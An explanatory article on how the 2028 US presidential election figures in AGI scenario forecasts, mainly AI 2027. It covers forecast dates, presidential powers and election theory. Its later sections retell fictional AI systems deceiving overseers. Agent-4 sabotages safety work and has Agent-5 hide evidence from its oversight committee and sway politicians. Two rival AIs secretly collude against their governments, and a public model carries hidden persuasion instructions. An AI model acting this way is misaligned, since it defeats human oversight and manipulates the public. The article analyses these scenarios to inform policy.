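# Presidential elections and party politics in AGI scenario forecasts

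## Scenario forecasts and the 2028 election calendar

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of a possible future, written to make a forecast concrete enough to criticise. In the literature on artificial intelligence, such stories mostly describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, might arrive. Several of them span the United States presidential election of 2028. If AGI arrives at about that time, it is unclear whether the election would affect the important choices about it or come after they had been made. The answer depends partly on the forecast dates, which keep changing, and partly on what a president can lawfully do about AI.

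The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027, and the story then splits into two endings. Most of it takes place during takeoff, the period in which AI automates AI research and capabilities rise very quickly. Takeoff leads to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

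### How the authors wrote AI 2027

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until the story reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. By its own account, the scenario was written with no particular outcome in mind. After one ending was finished, in which the race to superintelligence continues, a more hopeful branch was written from roughly the same premises. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act as governments, companies and AIs to see how a crisis might unfold. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work.

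AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an earlier scenario in 2021. It got many things wrong, but it anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the publication date might take the 2021 essay for a slightly garbled history of the years since. Alexander is hardly neutral, since he rewrote the text of AI 2027 to make it readable, but the correct predictions from 2021 are on record.

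AI 2027 is intended as an accurate prediction, not an endorsement of the events it describes. The same team's next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence to 2040. The team gives Plan A or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published that month (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). An election scene in AI 2027 is therefore a guess about how politics will go, while one in Plan A is a step that the plan needs. The distinction matters in practice because politicians are among the readers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027.

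The predictions in AI 2027 have dates, so they can be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that real progress on the measurable items was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%. The political predictions held up less well. The scenario had China merging its AI companies into one national effort from mid-2026, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now think they would have heard if that had happened. Their biggest numerical miss concerned how much AI is on Americans' minds, because the survey they had chosen to measure this had not moved. They suspect that they picked a poor survey, since AI seems to them far more prominent than a year earlier. The miss still matters because the scenario's election scenes depend on how much voters care about AI.

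AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded through the end of 2026, a period for which it could extrapolate straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI starts to speed up AI research in the scenario, and AI 2027 says events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than it depicts. The 2028 election falls in this less certain period, which is another reason to treat anything the scenario sets in that year with care.

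### The dates and the dispute over them

Late in 2025 Kokotajlo remarked that things were going somewhat slower than in AI 2027, and critics seized on the remark. One was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long doubted claims that AGI is near. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he argued that American policy rested on a fantasy, and pointed to the annoyance of Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI. He added that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". That term ends on 20 January 2029, so if Marcus is right, every decision about AGI itself will fall to whoever wins in 2028 or to a later president.

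In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for AI doom. The same month, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* gave his new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and about 2034 for superintelligence.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project replied that the press had compared two different statistics. The team's mode, the single most likely year, had been 2027, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, had always been somewhat later. The two can differ widely for a technology that might take decades. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still not reach a cumulative 50% until 2030. Some reports had also mistaken the default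 settings of the team's online model for Kokotajlo's opinion, when they were those of his co-author Eli Lifland, whose dates are later.

The reply is right about the statistics, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when AI 2027 came out. But Lifland and his co-authors contributed to the confusion by choosing that title and, as they conceded, by not reporting their medians very prominently. The scenario also describes the course of AI progress over 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase probably refers to the speed of progress, but a reader could easily think it refers to the date.

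Within three months the forecasts began to move the other way. They refer to several milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for research: a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
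- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team uses this as its definition of AGI.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and measures their "time horizon" for coding, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of this horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered his guess of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the late July interview with Rodriguez and Cox, his median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

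In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar answers. In the same post, the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The forecasts are therefore not evidence that politics will not matter.

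The newest revision is the largest. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026 that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, and their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

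The revised forecast was published in a hurry, with a warning about possible modelling errors, and cites the METR report as the biggest single reason for the change. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November, so the model was plainly missing something. Outside forecasters moved in the same direction, but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects much slower progress. In a conversation published on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, against more than 50% for Kokotajlo,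 and gave 2040 as his median for full automation.

They disagree about the software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and so improve AI research by many orders of magnitude. Erdil does not think the evidence supports high confidence in such a loop. But forecasters who expected faster progress have the better recent track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was, superforecasters most of all. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who were only a little too optimistic.

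### Where the milestones fall in the election calendar

States hold their primaries and caucuses in the first half of 2028, and the party conventions confirm the nominees in the summer. On Tuesday 7 November 2028, Americans vote for president, the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The new president takes office at noon on 20 January 2029. For the 74 days in between, the outgoing president keeps every power of the office. That will be Trump, if he serves out his term, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again.

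| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date | Place in the calendar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Next president's first year | Kokotajlo |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Around the end of the primaries | Kokotajlo |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Next president's midterm campaign | Kokotajlo |
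| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | Between vote and inauguration | Rodriguez and Cox |
| AI Futures Project authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Before the first primary | Lifland and colleagues |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | After the elections of 2032 and 2036 | Patel |

A small shift in a forecast's dates can change which president is in office. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo about the decision a president would face "in 2028 or 2029", and the two years will most likely fall under different presidents. The milestones also refer to systems inside the companies, which the public may not see for months. AI 2027 lists as a takeaway that the public will probably not know about the best capabilities as superintelligence approaches. An AI company could pass a milestone in the summer of 2028, and voters might not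 know about it by November.

### What a president can do, and what needs Congress

A president has considerable power over AI under existing law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' for national defence, and demand information from industry. Joe Biden used the act in October 2023 to order developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests. It is much less clear whether the act would let a president halt a training run, and no court has ruled on the question. In 1952, in the closest precedent, the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorised it.

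Export controls are quicker to use. The Commerce Department can require a licence to export advanced chips, software or technical know-how, and in October 2022 it used this power to cut China off from the best AI chips. A president can loosen the rules as easily as tighten them.

The federal government has leverage through procurement because it is a very large customer and can attach conditions to its contracts or take its business elsewhere. In AI 2027, the government gains more control over OpenBrain through a contract that the company signs partly to keep the president's favor.

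Executive orders direct federal agencies, and they bind private companies only where a statute already gives the president authority over them. They are also the power an election can undo fastest. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

A president can negotiate with other countries alone but needs two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Most international deals are instead executive agreements, which don't need that vote and are easier to make and to drop. For example, Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. Kokotajlo imagines cooperation with China less as a single treaty than as constant contact between hundreds of officials on each side, like that between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World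 War. A president could begin such cooperation without the Senate, and a successor could end it just as easily.

The more durable measures need Congress. Only Congress can pass a licensing law for powerful models, create and fund a new regulator, or make developers liable in federal law for the harm their systems do. It must also periodically renew most of the Defense Production Act. Kokotajlo suggests, among other things, requiring AI companies to spend 80% of their computing power on serving customers and only 20% on research and development. That would almost certainly take an act of Congress, because no existing statute obviously allows a president to impose it. Any AI bill still pending on 3 January 2029 expires that day, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress that follows the November election.

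## When an election can steer AI development

The president who takes office in January 2029 will be able to restrict chip exports, attach conditions to government contracts and negotiate with China over AI. The election matters for AI only if a different winner would have used those powers differently. Otherwise it is a formality on this subject, though it could still matter a great deal for taxes or abortion.

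### Selection and sanction

Political scientists describe two ways elections might give voters control. In selection, voters pick the candidate they expect to govern best. In sanction, they remove officeholders who did badly, and officeholders behave better because they fear removal. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), James Fearon defined one person as accountable to another when both understand that the first must act on the second's behalf, and the second has the power to reward or punish how well the first does it. Voters have that power over politicians, but they can use it only imprecisely, because a single vote has to cover everything a government did in four years.

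*Elections and Representation* (Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, 1999) describes a "mandate" view of selection, in which parties make proposals and explain how these would affect people's welfare, and citizens decide which they want. A candidate who promised to halt the largest AI training runs would be asking for such a mandate.

Fearon also argued that selection and sanction conflict. Forward-looking voters choose whoever seems likely to do better from now on, whatever the incumbent did, so they can't credibly threaten punishment. The conflict goes away if voters are looking for politicians who work hard on their behalf, because a bad record is then evidence of a bad politician. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models this case, with some politicians who always make an effort and opportunists who may shirk. It finds that good outcomes are always possible in the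 long run. Under some conditions voters can keep opportunists working, but under others they never fully discipline them and do better by voting them out.

But the result is about the long run, and sorting politicians this way may take several elections. That is of little use if the important decisions about AI all come within one presidential term.

### Five conditions

For voters to steer AI policy through their choice of president, five things have to be true:

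- The decision is still open when the winner takes office.
- The candidates differ on it.
- Voters know enough to tell the candidates apart.
- The winner controls the decision.
- The contest is fair.

Each condition can fail even if officials count every ballot honestly.

An election can come too late to affect part of a decision. Congress approved $700 billion for the bank rescue on 3 October 2008, a month before the presidential election. George W. Bush's Treasury committed about half of the money and left the rest to Barack Obama, so voters could still influence how the government spent the second half, but not whether there would be a rescue. Similarly, if a company hands its research over in August 2028 to AI systems whose goals nobody has managed to check, those systems could have trained their successors by the inauguration. The new president could decide how the government uses the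 successors, but it would be too late to prevent their training. This can happen without a takeoff too, since a president who tightens export rules cannot recall chips that companies have already shipped abroad.

The bank rescue also fails the condition that candidates differ, since Obama and his opponent John McCain both voted for it in the Senate. In 2028 the nominees might argue about data centres, jobs and deepfakes but agree that the US must stay ahead of China whatever the risk. Voters would then have a say on data centres but no choice about the race. Such agreement can be democratic if both candidates hold a position because most voters do. It is more worrying if donors or party insiders have narrowed the field, because many voters may then want something that nobody on the ballot offers.

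The election of November 1944 best illustrates the condition about knowledge. Americans chose between Franklin Roosevelt and Thomas Dewey while their government was secretly building an atomic bomb. The choice mattered greatly because Roosevelt's running mate, Harry Truman, approved the bomb's use nine months later, but ordinary voters could not have compared the candidates on the bomb. AI is much less secret than the bomb was, though companies' best systems are usually ahead of those the public can use. Secrecy also prevents politicians from explaining themselves. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in *Political Representation*, recommended judging representatives by the reasons they give for going against their constituents' wishes. A president who acts on classified tests of an AI system cannot give those reasons.

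Even with full disclosure, voters might not use the information. Achen and Bartels (2016), in *Democracy for Realists*, argue that most citizens pay little attention to politics and vote on how the times feel to them, especially the economy, and on loyalties usually formed in childhood. They argue that even the best-informed voters mostly choose according to their social identity, so elections don't give the public control of policy. They don't think sanction, in which voters punish incumbents for bad results, works much better, because voters also punish incumbents for events that no government controls. Their most famous example is Woodrow Wilson, who they say lost votes in New Jersey in 1916 because of shark attacks.

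Other political scientists dispute the shark result. Studies of what governments do, rather than what voters know, also tend to find that elections select and discipline politicians reasonably well. If Achen and Bartels are right, though, an election could change AI development even if voters' views on AI had little to do with the result. For example, petrol prices might decide the 2028 election, and the new president might then halt the largest training runs.

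Better-informed voters are not necessarily better off, because politicians change their behaviour when voters know more. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) showed in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* that this change involves a trade-off. For example, a president who knows that voters are watching for AI accidents might put effort into preventing visible ones and neglect a danger that shows no signs until late.

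The winner may also lack control of the decision. A candidate could promise a licensing law for powerful AI models, win, and then fail to get it through the Senate. A company or a foreign government could make the important choice before any federal agency reacts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people might lose influence over society without any sudden AI takeover. Politicians could still officially make the decisions while relying on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. It would then be hard to say who chose the policies in the orders a president signs.

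*Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, examines governments that hold real but unfair multi-party elections. Incumbents use state money, friendly media and the courts against their rivals. The opposition can still win, as Kenya's did in 2002, but it has to overcome large disadvantages. AI might give incumbents a new advantage. In one scenario in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a government agency and gets exclusive personal use of the best systems. The ruling party then wins landslides with precisely targeted messages, without needing to stuff ballot boxes. The scenario depends on AI being far more persuasive than human campaigners.

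Forethought, a research organisation, also worries about electoral commissions. Human officials can refuse an improper order or tell the press about it, but AI systems loyal to the head of state would do neither, so votes might no longer be counted honestly. Forethought recommends a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests.

### Elections as a formality

The idea that elections are partly for show is much older than the debate about AI. Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that voting lets people express their discontents and enthusiasms and feel involved, but gives them only a minor part in making policy. He was writing about ordinary American politics, so an election can be a formality without a coup or any other break with the constitution.

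AI might change the pressure on governments between elections. Kulveit and colleagues call elections an explicit feedback loop between citizens and the state, but think an implicit one may be even more important. States need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced. Countries that live on oil money need this cooperation less, and their governments tend to be more independent of their citizens. The same could happen in rich democracies if AI systems come to do most of the work and produce most of the tax revenue. Forethought also makes this comparison with oil states. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that important decisions might eventually become disconnected from citizens, and even from politicians, though people could still vote for what they want.

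Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) gives a reason to take the implicit pressure seriously. Fearon wrote that democracy lasts only if the people in government want to hold regular, competitive elections and every party is willing to accept the results. Citizens in his model can always protest or rebel, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that an AI-run security service could predict and prevent unrest. Rulers would then have less reason to hold fair elections or respect the results.

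Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a possible future in which Americans keep the right to vote but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. She was speaking to Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In her scenario, nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous state handouts. Meanwhile, a few very rich people decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes. *AI 2027* calls a similar arrangement "superficial democracy".

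Hadshar is not certain that things will go this way. She thinks AI could also make it easier for large numbers of people to coordinate, which might leave the majority stronger than before. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in general, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. An effective election could interrupt that progress.

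These processes look too slow to make the 2028 election meaningless. Even if AI research is largely automated by then, most federal revenue will probably still come from human workers and their employers, and most soldiers and officials will still be human. If the 2028 vote has no real effect on AI, the more likely reasons are that the decisions were made too early, were secret, or were outside the president's control. The oil-state comparison is more worrying for elections in 2032 and later.

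### Influence before the vote

Elections can also affect decisions about AI before anyone votes, because people in power adjust their choices when they expect to face voters. This can happen even if a decision comes too early for the winner to influence it.

Suppose in June 2028 a company asks the White House whether it may let AI systems run its research without human review. The company wants an answer within weeks, so the next president will have no say. But officials may refuse or insist on more tests because they worry that an accident in September would make their party lose the election.

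Jane Mansbridge, in *Rethinking Representation* (2003), distinguished anticipatory representation, in which politicians try to please voters at the next election, from the traditional kind, in which they try to keep the promises of the last campaign. Mansbridge argued that anticipatory representation fails the usual criteria for democratic accountability, which theorists had developed for promises, and needs different ones. That fits the AI case, where nobody may have made any promise about the decision.

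The effect requires that officials care about the next election, think they could lose it and expect voters to find out what they did. Secrecy weakens it, as it weakens the ordinary channel. Term limits also weaken the effect. *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared US governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those who could not. Taxes, spending and other policies changed when the governor could not run again, but only if the governor was a Democrat. This is some evidence that facing voters affects what politicians do, though we can learn little from it about a Republican president. Donald Trump cannot run again, so in 2028 the channel will probably work mostly through his party's nominee, the whole House of Representatives and the senators who are up for re-election. Company executives may also hold back if they expect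 a hostile administration.

Anticipating an election can also make things worse, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to hurry so that its successor inherits a finished decision. Joe Biden's administration issued a sweeping rule on AI chip exports in January 2025, a week before leaving office, and Trump's administration withdrew it in May. A later president can easily withdraw a rule but can't recover the weights of a dangerous model once a company has published them.

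Fear of the next election influences politicians only if they believe there will be one that can hurt them, and they may not believe this if takeoff is near. A leader who expected AI to make the government independent of voters by 2032 would have little reason to worry about what voters thought of decisions made in 2029.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how the conditions combine. All the inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, so the results are not forecasts.

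Suppose a decision must be made before takeoff begins, and a forecaster's median date for takeoff is the end of 2028. The chance that the decision is still open at the January 2029 inauguration is then about 49%. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the candidates differ on the decision if it is still open, and a 60% chance that the winner controls it if they differ. The chance that all three conditions hold is about 15%.

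The effect of moving the median depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. The table assumes that the waiting time, counted from the end of 2026, follows a lognormal distribution in which the true wait is within a factor of 2.7 of the median about two-thirds of the time. The last column also includes a 60% chance that voters know enough and a 90% chance that the contest is fair.

| Median date for takeoff | Chance that the decision is still open | Candidates also differ and winner has control | All five conditions hold |
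|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 24% | 7% | 4% |
| End of 2028 | 49% | 15% | 8% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 22% | 12% |

Moving the median takeoff date from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030 raises the probability that all three conditions hold from 15% to 22%. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project revised Kokotajlo's dates by almost two years. But the political assumptions matter at least as much as the date. If the candidates were 80% likely to differ and the winner 80% likely to have control, the probability would be 31% even with a median at the end of 2028. Under the original political assumptions it could never exceed 30%, however late takeoff came.

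The calculation is crude in several ways. Takeoff happens over a period, so if it began in December 2028, the next president would still face most of the decisions. The chances also depend on one another. If AI were visibly speeding up during the campaign, candidates would be more likely to disagree about it and voters more likely to pay attention, but there would be less time left to act. The figures also leave out anticipatory influence, which could change the dates. If the current government slowed AI down out of fear of the voters, more decisions would be left for the winner.

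## The 2028 campaign in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes the 2028 presidential election only in its slowdown ending, where the Vice President is far behind in March, catches up over the summer and wins easily in November. The race ending covers the same year but doesn't mention an election. The two endings split in October 2027, 13 months before the election, when a committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them.

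### An unpopular company

In AI 2027, the public dislikes AI well before it learns the most alarming facts. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027 OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap model that is still better than the company's typical employee. Only 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, while 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, for a net approval of −35%. In August net approval is falling towards −40%.

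This has little effect on the speed of AI development. OpenBrain's American rivals ask for immediate regulation to slow the company down, but they are too late because the President already backs it. The White House knows AI is deeply unpopular, but thinks holding back would mean a catastrophic loss to China. It offers voters job training and unemployment insurance, points to a booming stock market and concentrates on the arms race.

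Secrecy also protects OpenBrain. In January 2027, only the company's leaders, the team that built its newest model, a few dozen officials and many Chinese spies know what the model can do. In May, when staff need security clearances under a government contract, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have found signs by September 2027 that Agent-4, a new model better than any human at AI research, has its own goals and is quietly sabotaging work that might reveal them. In October a whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times, which also reports tests showing that Agent-4 could help make biological weapons and automate most white-collar jobs. The story causes a huge backlash, which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers.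 Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

In the slowdown ending, that 20% puts AI at the top of Gallup's poll on the question for the first time. Mass unemployment is not the cause, since unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones. The 20% is one of the scenario's riskier predictions, because when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their forecasts for 2025, the one for public attention to AI was the furthest off numerically.

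### Two votes out of ten

The leak frightens the White House, which was already nervous about the speed of AI progress and OpenBrain's power. It expands its contract with the company to set up the Oversight Committee, where several government employees and OpenBrain's leaders manage the project together. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down when OpenBrain's employees protest.

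The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, with a majority for continuing to use Agent-4 in the race ending and for slowing down to reassess in the slowdown ending. Everything before the vote is identical, so humanity's fate in *AI 2027* depends on two of the ten votes. The executives on the committee are unelected, and the officials answer to a president whose party is about to nominate someone else.

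In the slowdown ending, the committee chooses to slow down because of immense public pressure and its members' own fears about Agent-4. The public therefore influences people in power a year before it can vote. This influence is unreliable, though, because the members face the same public anger in the race ending and continue anyway.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to October 2027 and wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from there. The scenario's only presidential campaign is therefore in the branch they found less plausible. They claim only that the Vice President might win in 2028 if the committee first votes to slow down and researchers then learn to control superintelligence within a few months.

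### The Vice President's campaign

In the slowdown ending, the government gains much more control over AI before the campaign begins. The committee first limits Agent-4, and OpenBrain shuts it down after researchers catch it lying. Congress approves a few payments to workers who have lost their jobs, similar to those made during the COVID pandemic. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act to end the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. It is doubtful that the act allows this, but no court rules on the question because the companies' leaders accept the deal in exchange for places in the merged project.

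In February 2028 the President asks a new AI, Safer-3, how to deal with China. It sets out three options: do nothing, race hard, or make a deal. He chooses to race, a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose".

A few weeks later, when the Vice President goes into the Super Tuesday primaries, AI is the public's top concern, and people mostly want it to stop. The Vice President, whose name and party the scenario leaves out, therefore says little about the administration's record of pushing AI forward and campaigns on having prevented OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence. All the candidates support some kind of safety net for people who lose their jobs, want to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders, and promise to win the race with China while staying safe.

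OpenBrain's net approval is around −20% by this point, better than in the previous summer, before anyone had heard of Agent-4. AI 2027 doesn't explain the recovery, but the government's takeover may have reassured people.

The Vice President's message would look rather different to voters if they knew, as the committee does, that the President decided to race the month before. In April, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4. Some people there beg for more time to check it, because AIs wrote most of the tests and the safety case, but the company goes ahead because it fears DeepCent. The President tells the public in May, after the primaries are over. The Vice President gives a stirring speech about superhuman AI as he accepts his nomination, and both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. AI 2027 puts his convention in May, although the real ones will be in the summer,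 and it covers the campaign in much less detail than computing power.

The campaign turns in July, when the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China and offers to betray it. The two AIs divide the resources of space between them, then write a second treaty for the public that gives both governments practically everything they want. To enforce it, both countries will replace their AI chips with new ones that can only run a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which will also secretly enforce the AIs' own bargain. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Americans also hear only about the public treaty. They love it, and the Vice President's poll numbers rise sharply.

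By September the Vice President leads by five points. When people at town halls ask him who controls the AIs, he refers vaguely to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4. His opponent demands more information and argues that Congress, not an unelected committee, should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. This satisfies most of the public, and he wins easily in November.

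A comeback like this is plausible. George H. W. Bush, the last sitting vice president to win the presidency, trailed Michael Dukakis by 17 points in a July 1988 poll and beat him by almost eight. Peace with China and a booming economy would help most incumbents. But several causes overlap in the summer of 2028, and it is hard to know how much each contributes. Besides the treaty, the administration has slowed the arms buildup and released more information. Politicians have Safer-4 to advise them. Millions of voters are presumably also talking to the public version of Safer-4, which has instructions they know nothing about.

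### Equal access and its limits

In March, the Oversight Committee considers who may use Safer-3 for campaigning. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and tests in February found that with a government's resources it could easily outdo the CIA at influencing mass opinion. The members support different candidates, but none of them can get its help secretly, because a rule they made in November lets every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models. The rule was meant to stop members from using a superintelligence to plot against each other.

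Some committee members argue that the sitting government should be able to ask Safer-3 which policies people want, since this would help the public and improve the government's chances in the election. Others reply that the same argument applies to every competing candidate. The committee gives both major parties equal access.

The committee keeps the election fair for two reasons. Some members are idealists, while others fear a whistleblower and expect Congress, the public and the courts to react badly if the committee seems to be choosing the next president. The fear is credible because a leak led to the committee's creation, but it also depends on the members being divided and on outsiders still being able to hurt them. By September the committee includes the President and several of his allies but few supporters of his party's opponent, and the election stays fair only because enough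 members vote for that.

AI 2027 calls this help "mostly-symmetric". Safer-4 can write speeches for either candidate. If it tells the President how to handle a crisis or which policies would be popular, the opposition candidate can get the same advice and try to stop him from taking the credit.

The arrangement leaves out a lot of people. The argument that prevailed in March was about competing candidates, but the access goes to parties, and neither party has a nominee at that point. A primary challenger would presumably have to ask the party's leaders for access, and they may well prefer another candidate. In the Vice President's party, those leaders would be his allies, who would have the most reason to refuse someone running to shut down AI altogether.

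In AI 2027, both major-party candidates get a superhuman AI adviser, but third-party and independent candidates don't. This matters more than usual because most people in the scenario want AI to stop, while every major candidate promises to win the race with China. An independent could campaign on stopping AI, but would have to compete without the AI's advice. The whole House and a third of the Senate are also up for election, and AI 2027 doesn't specify whether those candidates can use the AI. Those races also matter for who controls AI, because the Vice President's opponent wants Congress to control it.

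Equal access also seems to leave the opposition at a disadvantage. The committee's members can read the logs of everyone who uses the advanced models, except for ordinary consumers. Unless the committee also exempts campaigns, the President's allies could read everything the opposing campaign asks Safer-4. The opposition would also have to trust advice from an AI that takes its orders from that committee. The scenario's explanatory box on power grabs describes this danger, saying that AIs could seem to help a rival while secretly giving it bad advice.

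Even honest advice helps an incumbent more, because the President can sign a treaty, release documents or change a policy next week, while the challenger can only promise to. In AI 2027, the treaty that turns the presidential race comes from the government, and speechwriting for the opponent could not match its effect.

The largest gap in the committee's rule is probably the public model. The rule covers help to campaigns, and the smaller version of Safer-4 released in May is not helping a campaign. It does have instructions to improve public feeling about AI, which the public doesn't know about, according to a footnote. This could help the Vice President even if the model never mentions him. In March his problem was that people were angry about AI, so anything that makes them like AI better will help the party in office. The size of the effect would depend on how persuasive AI can be in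 ordinary conversation, which experiments have begun to measure. The secrecy is a problem even if the effect is small, because the opponent can't object to instructions he doesn't know about.

### A year without an election

The decisive political events in the race ending happen in late 2027. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5, which is better at office politics than any group of humans, hides evidence that would make the Oversight Committee stop and shows the committee plenty of evidence that would make it more trusting.

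China, now three months behind and scared, offers unprecedented concessions in November in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he nods. He rejects a popular policy just as the primary campaign is starting, apparently without worrying about how much it will hurt his party.

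In December 2027, eleven months before the election, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get access to Agent-5, and most of them talk to it for hours every day. It slants its advice slightly and trades favours, for example by suggesting that a certain senator might support its plans in exchange for help with something else. Some politicians refuse to use it and lose out to rivals who do. Politics becomes friendlier and less partisan. According to *AI 2027*, this is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

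The account of 2028 then describes job losses, robots and an arms race, and moves on to 2029 without identifying the president. The election presumably takes place, since nobody cancels it. The result would not change the story, because both candidates would have Agent-5 as an adviser and the winner would inherit a government that almost always accepts Agent-5's recommendations. In 2029 human leaders are in charge only in appearance, and in 2030 the AIs kill everyone.

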